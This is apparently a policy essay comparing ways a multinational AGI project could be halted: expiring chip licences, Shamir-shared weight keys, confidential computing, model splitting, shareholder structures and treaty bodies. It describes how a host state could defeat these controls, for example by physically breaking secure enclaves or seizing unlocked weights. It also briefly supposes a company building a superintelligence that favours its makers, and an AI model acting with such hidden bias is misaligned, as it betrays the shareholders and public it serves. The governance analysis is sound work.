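Expiring licences would also let the founders share control in a different way. Ansari describes a proposal for chips whose licences need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If the AGI project required six of its nine founders to approve each renewal, the results would be better than under either of the designs that MacAskill mentions:

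- If the US expelled the others, it couldn't renew its licences.
- If at least four founders wanted a halt, they could refuse renewal and let the current licences run out.
- If one small founder objected, the other eight could continue without it.

Six of nine is also the proportion of founders that MacAskill would require for major decisions. The treaty could make each renewal a major decision, which would give the founders a legal right to withhold it. The US might still refuse to give any four allies that power. Ansari considers the political objection to remote disabling more serious than the technical one, because many states will not accept a central authority having such leverage over them. Sharing the authority among several governments should help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

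The technology is even less mature than the off-switches. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and finds no prototype. One open problem is what the chips should do when a government doesn't respond. If they keep running, a host can keep its data centres going by cutting its partners' communications. But if they shut down, a cyberattack that took four founders offline could stop the whole project. Protection against seizure requires the chips to shut down, so the founders would need reliable backup channels for sending their approvals.

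## Model weights that no member can unlock alone

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights, "if technically feasible", and divide access to them among the nine founding members. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of them (six) agreed. Like the kill switches, this is meant to stop the US from taking AGI for itself. It might also let a group of founders halt the project, because a model can't run or train further if nobody can decrypt its weights.

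### Dividing a secret among several holders

A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, so the project would probably encrypt them with a short key and then divide the key. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in the 1970s, or a similar method.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine founders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each founder would carry 56 keys. Shamir's scheme uses algebra instead of physical locks and keys.

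Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Shamir makes the secret the polynomial's value at *x* = 0 and gives each member a different point on the curve. Any *k* members can work out the curve and read off the secret.

Suppose there are three members, any two of whom should be able to recover the key, and the key is 7. Two points are enough to fix a line, so the method uses a line with a random slope, say 3:

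*y* = 7 + 3*x*

Member A gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. B gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 13, and C gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 16. If B and C pool their points, they see that the line rises by 3 at each step. They can then go back two steps from B's point to *x* = 0, where the value is 13 − 6 = 7.

A has only one point, and many lines pass through it. But if A knows that the slope is a positive whole number, A can tell that the key is below 10. Shamir prevents this leak by working modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 11, the three values become 10, 2 and 5. B and C still find a slope of 3, and two steps back from B's point is 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A now learns nothing, because each possible key from 0 to 10 fits A's point with exactly one slope. A real key might have 256 bits, or about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

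### Six of nine founders

For the AGI project, the polynomial would have degree five and each founder would hold one of nine points. The US would need points from five other founders to recover the key. Any four founders could block this by refusing, since the remaining five would be one point short.

The US's 52% of the votes would give it no extra say over unlocking the weights. Six of the other eight founders could unlock them against American objections and run the model on their half of the computers. The US would probably not accept that, but Shamir's method can give important members extra points. If the US had four points, the others had one each and the threshold was nine, the US would still need five partners. The other eight together would be one point short, so the US could block an unlocking by itself.

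If each founder held one point, up to three could lose theirs without harm. If four founders destroyed their points and nobody had a backup or a readable copy, the model would be permanently lost. That would be a very strong way to halt work on it, but a hostile state that destroyed four points could do the same to a model that cost $1 trillion.

The US might also try to steal points from its partners over several years. As a defence, Shamir suggests periodically issuing new points on a different polynomial with the same constant term. Points from different polynomials can't be combined, so a spy would have to steal five from the same one.

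### Locking the weights again

MacAskill doesn't say whether the project would lock the weights again after unlocking them. If it didn't, four founders who became alarmed a month into a training run couldn't stop it by refusing to unlock the weights.

Shamir's paper describes a company whose cheques need three executives' approval. A machine combines the points on their cards into a signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. An AGI project would need a similar routine. Every two weeks, say, or whenever a test revealed a dangerous new ability, the data centre could save the state of the run, encrypt it with a new key, divide that key among the founders and erase every readable copy. Training would then stop by default, and four founders could keep it stopped by not supplying their shares of the key.

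Encrypting the weights this way would avoid a problem with the kill switches, which is that anyone who uses one might be overriding a lawful vote to continue. If the rules require six founders to unlock the weights, each founder is entitled to withhold its point. But the draft treaty doesn't mention the encryption, so the US could argue that a simple majority vote to continue obliged the other founders to hand over their points. The treaty would need to state that founders may refuse and when the weights will be locked.

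Even then, the refusal would apply only to the existing model. A new training run starts from random numbers, so there is nothing to unlock. To prevent the project from starting over, the founders would also need control over the chips or a vote on each new run.

The closest published design is for rules built into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests letting the rules expire after, for example, three months. All the approving states would have to sign new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single state could hold the system hostage. If the AGI project copied that extension rule, each founder would have less power to halt training, because five founders could keep it going against the wishes of the other four.

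Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state that has bypassed the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Similarly, a founder with a secret readable copy of the model could join three worried founders in refusing to unlock it, and then be the only one able to use it.

A refusal shouldn't necessarily cut off hospitals or businesses that rely on the project's older models. The project could use separate keys for models in training and models already in service. But a finished model that can do AI research would need to be locked with the models in training, because otherwise development could continue during a halt.

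### The weights are readable while the model works

Dividing the key protects a stored model well. If the US seized a data centre where every copy was locked, it would have the chips but would still need five partners to unlock the model. But chips ordinarily need the unlocked weights to train or run a model, and an AGI would probably be running almost all the time. A host could wait until the founders had unlocked the model and then seize a readable copy, which would defeat the scheme whatever the threshold.

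Some designs would keep the readable weights inside the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt any weights that leave them and a release could require joint authorisation from several parties. That makes the model harder to copy but doesn't stop the people who run the data centre from misusing it there. A host that seized the site intact might be able to use the AGI until the next locking date.

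### Confidential computing is cheap but vulnerable to the host

Confidential computing is the most practical technology for this. It uses processor features to hide data and weights from whoever operates the machine. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which outsiders can check. Each founder could therefore send its point only to machines running the agreed software, which would include the instruction to lock the weights again after two weeks.

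The slowdown from confidential computing is now fairly small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in speed when running models on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a newer machine with eight B200 chips, with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% when running models. Training took 10–13% longer in a standard number format and 24% longer in a more compact one. Nearly all of the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips.

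If the 10–13% held for a $1 trillion training run, it would add $100–130 billion to the cost. The real increase could be larger, because a frontier run uses many thousands of machines and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. They note that the protection blocks the usual direct route between chips in different machines, but they didn't measure the effect. Newer hardware may reduce the increase. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips at close to normal speed.

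Security is the bigger problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that attackers with physical access could defeat the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. A host state has as much physical access as it wants. It might even make an unprotected machine pass the founders' checks, leading them to send their points directly to it.

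According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a scheme in which only certain chips can decrypt the weights is unlikely to withstand physical attack unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. Tougher enclosures and foreign inspectors on site would help. Weights also need stronger protection than chip licences do. Breaking the licence on one chip gives a host the use of only that chip, but Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

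### Computing without ever unlocking the weights

Either of two cryptographic methods could, in principle, keep the weights locked even while the model is running. With secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold part of the weights and calculate the model's output together, without anyone assembling the whole. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work directly on encrypted numbers.

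Both are far too slow for a frontier model. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models in these ways. The largest model run under full protection of the conventional kind had 13 billion parameters, a record unbroken since 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. The paper projects that a protected model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours to produce each token, or piece of a word, compared with tens of milliseconds for an unprotected model.

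At 405 billion parameters, the fastest method would need about 6.4 minutes per token, not counting preparation, so a 500-token answer would take more than two days. Most of the systems also assume that all parties follow the agreed steps, which a government in the middle of a seizure wouldn't do.

Das and colleagues cover only running finished models, and they put the slowdown at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If training slowed by even a factor of 1,000, a 90-day run would take almost 250 years.

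### Giving each member some of the layers

A simpler approach is to split the model itself. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each party hold different layers of a neural network, the successive stages through which it processes information. Every step of training or use then needs all the parties, so a founder could halt the work by switching off computers on its own territory, without relying on locks inside an American data centre.

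If each of the nine founding countries stored different layers of the model, the delays would be tolerable for running it. Sending each token's calculations through all nine countries in turn would add at least a fifth of a second, because the route is about 40,000 km long. Training would be harder because it moves far more data between layers. Storing each layer in only one country would also give every founder a veto. To let any six of the nine proceed, the project would have to store each layer in at least four countries.

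A host that seized its own layers could try to retrain the missing ones. Martic and colleagues tested this by erasing one layer of a trained network and measuring how much training it took to restore the original performance. The difficulty depended more on which layer was missing than on how many parameters it had. Their networks classified images or played video games and were tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of how long an AGI's missing layers would delay a government with half the project's chips. For example, if the original training run took 90 days on all the project's chips and retraining took 10% as much computation, half the chips would finish it in 18 days.

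### How many founders should have to agree

The project would have to choose a threshold whichever method it used. The table assumes one point per founder. The last column again uses an invented 5% chance per year that each founder, independently of the others, wants to block the project for a bad reason.

| Founders needed to unlock | Partners the US needs | Founders that can block | Chance of a bad block in a year |
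|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.06% |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 7% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 37% |

A higher threshold makes it harder for the US to unlock the model after a seizure, and also lets fewer founders prevent training from resuming. It therefore helps with both protection against seizure and the ability to halt, which usually conflict. But it also lets smaller groups block the project by mistake, to extract concessions or because someone has hacked them. The model also becomes easier to lose, since with a threshold of eight, destroying two points would be enough.

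Seven looks better than six on these figures, since bad blocks would still be rare. But governments would have a reason to coordinate if they could expect concessions at every locking date. The US would also have to accept that three smaller founders, which together would have paid less than 6% of the cost on average, could stop a training run for as long as they liked.

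## International shareholders in a company under one state's law

Weighted votes, kill switches and divided keys all depend on a treaty that governments would have to negotiate before the project could start. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes relying mainly on company and property law instead. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to take them over.

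Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rivals such as China, could buy its shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. The board would meet more often than most and have its own resources for oversight. The US might help the company get ahead by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company would be better than several. He intends the model for the period before superintelligence and offers it as an option to compare with others, without strongly committing to it.

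### Why a company might suit short timelines

If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not have time to create a new international organisation. Companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist, and Bostrom regards today's AI industry as a rough version of his model. Alphabet and Meta were already listed when he wrote. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to join them at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*

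Bostrom thinks a government project like the Manhattan Project would need enormous public funding and meet resistance from the owners and staff of AI companies. It would also exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. A CERN for AGI would include more of them, but its international staff would make secrets hard to keep, and it might be too slow to compete. He finds Intelsat closer to his own model because its members invested for a return. But an Intelsat for AGI would need a treaty, and many governments might struggle to pay for their shares.

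Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread the benefits more equally than an American national project. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts the index at perhaps 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership, and at 0.96 for an AGI owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The comparison is reasonable for who would get the money, but voting power could be much more concentrated.

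### What the board and the shareholders could stop

AGI Corp's managers could halt a training run the same day, and the board could order them to. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors run the business, and courts rarely overrule decisions that directors make carefully and in good faith. The board could therefore give up some profit for safety with little legal risk. Directors would have still more freedom to do this if AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, as Bostrom suggests it might be, because they would have to balance a stated public purpose against profit.

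A board might find this power hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A board that ordered an expensive halt could face similar opposition. If several companies were developing AGI, the others could also keep training.

Shareholders would take much longer to force a halt. They can't normally order managers to stop a training run, and their votes on particular policies are mostly advisory. They would have to elect directors who favoured a halt, and they usually vote only once a year.

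Foreign shareholders might not have enough votes to halt the project. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of shares. Class A shares carry 1 vote each, class B 10 and class C 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but the company could restrict classes B and C to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and could allocate class C to "key parties" as founder shares. His illustration assumes that 0.1% of the shares are class C and the rest are class A, which would give class C just over half the votes.

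| Shareholders | Share of equity | Votes if all shares are equal | Votes with class C shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign country at the 20% limit | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Three foreign countries at the limit | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Holders of class C | 0.1% | 0.1% | Just over 50% |

Three countries could together elect a new board if votes were equal, but class C shares could let a few founders outvote everyone else in the world. Foreign governments could gain real power by holding class C shares themselves, and Bostrom mentions that the US might offer such shares to countries that help it restrict exports to rivals.

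A "golden share" would be more precise, because it can give its holder a veto over one kind of decision, such as starting a training run. Its effect would depend largely on who held it. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Within months, the government reportedly used the share to stop US Steel from winding down work at a plant in Illinois. A host with a similar share in AGI Corp might use it to prevent a halt.

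Individual foreigners would have very little influence. Many would own their shares through pension or index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Bostrom cites an estimate that three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, recalls in a comment on Bostrom's paper that people like him would have invested through a vehicle whose manager held all the votes.

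Foreign governments could also apply pressure by banning AGI Corp's products in their own countries, which would reduce its revenue but not stop its training. If the company were a public benefit corporation, they could sue it in the US for neglecting its mission. Delaware lets shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's stock bring such a case, but a judge would be unlikely to order a halt.

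### What the host could stop

The US government would have much clearer authority. It could halt development of more advanced models until AGI Corp met safety and security standards. It could also stop every other developer on its territory, which no company's board could do.

Bostrom thinks this creates a kind of dual veto, since a development would go ahead only if the company and the government both favoured it. A government-run project would have only one veto. This is an advantage, but both vetoes would be American, and the company might lose its veto in a dispute with the government. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept and prioritise its orders. A president who wanted a new model for military use might try to use the act to make the company resume training, although it is unclear whether the act goes that far.

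Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI were improving very rapidly. He suggests that senior officials might meet regularly with the company, or that the government might place representatives inside it or create a board to monitor it continuously. With enough legal authority, such officials could stop a run within hours.

### Protecting the investment and protecting control

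Bostrom's model also needs safeguards against expropriation, in which the government takes the company's property or profits. He draws on methods that oil and mining companies use in unstable countries. The history of those methods is not very reassuring. Between 1973 and 1980, Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages. Although it paid them and still wanted their expertise and customers, they lost control of the oil.

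A host with AGI might not need investors' expertise or future money, especially if the project became a de facto world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises.

Bostrom relies heavily on the US Constitution. The US and Britain agreed during the Second World War to keep cooperating on atomic energy after it ended, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology they had developed together. Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. The Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property, is much harder to change, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

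That protects their money much better than their control. Porcaro notes that the clause doesn't otherwise limit what the government can take, including company shares, and thinks the US might be able to seize control of Anthropic at a steep discount. Under Bostrom's illustrative rules, the government would need only the class C shares to control AGI Corp. If the company were worth $1.4 trillion and all its shares had the same price, these would cost $1.4 billion. Their extra votes would make them worth more, but the government still wouldn't have to buy out the foreigners with class A shares, who would keep their right to dividends in a company that the US controlled.

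Compensation can also come too late to matter. The US seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. Investors from a hostile country might lose even their income for a time, since the president can freeze foreign assets in an emergency.

Bostrom would add several other safeguards:

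- **Pledges.** The host's leaders would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. These promises would be easiest to break if they were informal, but even a law would last only until Congress repealed it.
- **Lobbying.** This has helped American defence companies, which also spread their factories across important political districts. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable because they would have huge profits and relatively few workers.
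- **Foreign holding companies.** A company abroad could own some of the intellectual property. That might help in a lawsuit, but the government could still use any model weights stored in an American data centre.
- **Influential investors.** Politicians and rich people who owned shares would have a reason to oppose confiscation. But a government could win them over by protecting their dividends while it took command of the AI.
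- **Data centres and weights abroad.** The US couldn't seize everything at once, and other governments could take over the sites on their territory. This would still matter after AGI, though each new site would give another government a model to seize.

The investors who discourage a seizure might also discourage a halt, because a long pause could wipe out much of their wealth. One commenter on Bostrom's paper warned that owning shares in a leading AI company gives people a financial reason not to criticise the company or support stricter regulation. A government that spread ownership among its own officials and donors could become less willing to use its power to halt the project.

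Bostrom's technical safeguard is the only one that would let foreign governments physically stop the American data centres. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. In his example, any two thirds of the countries could halt the machines by staying silent. With nine countries, six could do this, because the data centres would need at least four messages to keep running.

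This arrangement resembles the expiring licences for chips, and a host with physical access could attack it in the same ways. Bostrom intends it to protect investors' contractual rights. AGI Corp's charter would need to say whether foreign governments could also withhold their messages if the company respected those rights but was training a dangerous model.

### Whether investors could trust the US

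Some critics think that foreign governments can't trust any American promise under President Trump. Bostrom calls this an overstatement, because international investors still want American assets and interest rates on 30-year US government bonds are not very high by historical standards. But the US has a strong reason to repay its lenders, because it wants to borrow again, so demand for its bonds is weak evidence that it would leave others in control of AGI.

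The US government may also become a shareholder. In June 2026 Trump said that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) described Altman's reported suggestion that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Others favor nationalization. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that such a dangerous technology can't be left to oligarchs, and *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for a takeover if the companies fail commercially.

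*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) examines which forms of government ownership share out AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would mainly share out the gains. It might make the government slower to order a halt, because a halt would lower the value of its shares.

### Other objections and Bostrom's replies

Wei Dai objects that the model could bring vast wealth to founders and early investors who, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He would allow higher taxes on extreme gains, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%.

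Another critic worries that the people running a company could build a superintelligence that favours them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answers that officials abuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. That is a fair reply when the alternative is a government project. But shareholders would have trouble detecting such a bias in the AI, and by the time they did, replacing the board might not help.

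The objection that matters most for a halt is that Bostrom's model does little for people who want to stop AGI altogether. Bostrom largely agrees. He says his paper compares ways to develop AGI and doesn't address whether anyone should, and he thinks alignment is more likely to succeed than a shutdown. His model could still accommodate a temporary pause, which would be easier with a single company. But the US would have to suppress that company's rivals, and China might be less willing to give up its own projects for an American company than for a joint one.

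### Stopping the company without taking it over

American law distinguishes between regulating a company and seizing it. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. The case took eight weeks, though, which might be too long if the company already had AGI. Congress had not authorised the steel seizure, but it could authorise a future one.

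A law for AGI Corp could let a regulator stop training but forbid the government from operating the models or copying their weights. It would also need to specify whether investors could claim compensation for a halt. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early. A government that expected a much larger bill from AGI Corp's shareholders might hesitate to stop a dangerous training run.

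Even with a good law, the US could halt AGI Corp quickly only if its officials had access to the data centres and understood how the company worked. The same access and knowledge would make it much easier for them to keep the machines running under government control.

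## Bodies that could stop the project from outside

AGI Corp's regulator would belong to the host government, so other states would have to trust the host to order a halt and not to take over the company. An outside body could avoid this problem if it could stop the work but not continue it.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for dividing these roles. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian reactors and regulated their safety. Critics thought its enthusiasm for reactors made it lenient, and in 1974 Congress moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AGI project's director and members would have similarly mixed motives.

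Outside bodies may stop work too readily because they lose little from a needless halt. They also know less about the model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that some developers claim to test their own models better than outsiders can, because they know how to draw out a model's abilities. But a developer has a reason to design tests that its product will pass. Outside testers may therefore need access to the model's inner workings, which a host might refuse to protect its secrets.

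Four proposals would give outsiders different ways to halt an AGI project. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government safety institutes could require a pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines a US-led project with an international agency and an agreement to withhold chips from states that break the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025, would ban frontier training without creating a joint project. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, would put most frontier computers under an international body and let member states switch them off.

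| Arrangement | Who decides | What triggers a halt | Votes needed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National AI safety institutes | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | No rule given | Each state pauses work on its own territory |
| Belfield's plan | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Failure to meet safety and security standards | No rule given for the agency | Regulators stop the run, and other states withhold chips |
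| MIRI's draft agreement | The US and China, with a technical body | Training above a fixed limit, or worrying behaviour below it | Either country can refuse a new run or veto an order to pause | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international body and, separately, its members | Dangerous development or misuse | Perhaps 30% of members for the off-switches, one state for force | Loss of access, off-switches and, as a last resort, force |

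The hardest case for all four is a run in American data centres that the US refuses to stop.

### A pause ordered by national safety institutes

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, frontier training could continue as long as it passed inspection. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the US and China to be effective. The safety institutes would set the compute threshold. Thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

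Institutes would test each model above the threshold periodically during training. Auditors would also check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. A joint international laboratory would face the same rule as a company. This answers the main objection to MAGIC, whose own training would be exempt from the cap it imposed on everyone else.

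The treaty is less clear about what happens when the evidence is weak. In one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, a pause follows if they determine that it does. Inconclusive tests would therefore stop training under the first sentence but not under the second. Such results will probably be common. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe, and small changes in the wording of prompts can change the results considerably.

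The institutes also need a rule for disagreements, as MAGIC's national leaders would. If one institute's finding is enough to halt the project, every member has a veto, but if all the institutes must agree, the host can protect its own run. Requiring any three institutes to agree would be a reasonable compromise, as it would be for the founders' kill switches.

Even then, the other institutes might depend on the American one for their evidence. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues warn that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. The institutes are also usually part of their governments. The US institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, belongs to the Commerce Department. A president who wanted a training run to continue would therefore have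 considerable influence over its findings.

If the US ignored a valid order, the treaty would provide no other way to stop the run, because each state is responsible for enforcing pauses on its own territory. Scholefield and colleagues think an international inspectorate might be useful, and it could at least quickly confirm that the run was continuing. They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to take part, and other members could withdraw these from the US. But the treaty's listed provisions contain no penalties, and trade restrictions would probably work too slowly to stop a run already under way.

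### An agency backed by control over chips

Belfield supplies a penalty: states that don't follow the rules would lose access to the most advanced chips.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set standards for frontier training, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. National regulators would approve individual training runs and stop those that broke the rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would then bar members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any state that didn't comply with the agency's standards. In one respect, this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

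Belfield proposes that a partnership between the US, its allies and leading AI companies carry out the largest training runs. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs but the US kept control and had first access. The data centres would be in the US, protected by its security agencies. Belfield considers giving members equal votes, votes weighted by funding or a veto each, but thinks all three risk gridlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US to make the decisions and consult its allies, who could leave if they objected.

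He ranks this allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. But he ranks it first on safety partly because it would have several decision-makers, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the US would decide.

The agency wouldn't be very independent of the project. Belfield thinks it could oversee the partnership, but he expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, so the project's members would largely be supervising themselves. He also wants the agency to promote frontier AI while making it safe, the combination of duties that Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission.

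If the US defied the agency, its allies could cut off its chip supply. Belfield argues that states can't avoid this penalty by stockpiling, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. Like any embargo, it would affect later training runs more than the current one. The allies would also take a large risk, since Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the US for their defence against China. Belfield acknowledges this dependence when considering a rival allied project without the US, which he regards as a poor second choice. Cutting off chips would work much better against a smaller host that imports all of them, such as the United Arab Emirates.

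The agency would have more power if it could act before a run began. Belfield suggests requiring joint approval to start a frontier run, much like the shared chip licences Ansari describes. He is mainly concerned with smuggled chips, but the agency could hold one of the keys to the project's own data centres.

But the US might not let inspectors check the chips. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips and checking only whether someone has tampered with their monitoring features.

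### A ban run by the US and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a pause that waits for those abilities to appear may come too late. Their draft agreement therefore starts with a halt.

Like MAGIC, it would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

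The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train. This is its most controversial measure, and MIRI's researchers say they wish it weren't necessary. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on training runs would be effective for only a few years. After five years, a run at the legal limit would match one 243 times larger today, which is close to the size of recent frontier runs.

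#### Who can stop a run under the draft

The Executive Council, initially the US and China, needs unanimity for its own decisions, and either country can also veto the technical body's.

Under these rules, either country's inspectors can easily prevent a run from starting by refusing permission, but stopping a run that has started is harder. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, but on a plain reading the US could veto an order to pause an American run. The agreement could partly fix this by making approvals expire every week unless both countries' inspectors renewed them. Either country could then stop the other's run by refusing to renew its approval.

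The host country could also obstruct an investigation. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so if China requested an inspection in Nevada, the US could block it. The US could apparently also block a finding that it had violated the agreement. Because the US and China could act together quickly against any other country, the draft restrains other countries more firmly than these two, which are the most likely to host a frontier project.

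If the US kept training in violation of the agreement, other states would have to enforce it themselves. Any party with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging, seizing or destroying the computers. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. Its action would have to be proportionate, and it would have to announce its target and the conditions for stopping. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, but that promise seems unlikely to hold if the target is a nuclear power's largest data centre.

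A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's researchers mention stronger safeguards against withdrawal, including switches that would let the US and China permanently disable each other's clusters. They leave these out to keep the draft's deterrents to a minimum.

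#### How the halt could end

The agreement has no expiry date, and MIRI's researchers think the halt might need to last for decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have solved relevant problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
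- A cautious, globally monitored AI project is in place.

The last condition means the halt could end with a multinational AGI project, whose members would again have to decide who could stop it.

Relaxing the rules permanently requires the Council's consensus, so either the US or China could prolong the halt alone. If both wanted to resume, the other parties could recommend against it but couldn't prevent it. The 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a public statement from late 2025 that called for a ban until superintelligence had both broad scientific support and strong public approval, but the draft's amendment procedure doesn't require public approval.

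### Deterrence and shared off-switches

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on fear of retaliation instead of a treaty. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI if it could prevent this by sabotaging the rival's project. Data centres are vulnerable to sabotage, and a government that expects it has little reason to make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

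The analogy is imperfect because a nuclear attack is usually obvious, whereas a government enforcing MAIM has to judge how close a rival's secret research is to a dangerous result. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reduce this risk by communicating their limits in advance and monitoring one another's projects, possibly with jointly controlled off-switches. A multinational project could be a target too. If MacAskill's nine founders approached AGI without China, China might see the project as an American bid for dominance with some allied investors.

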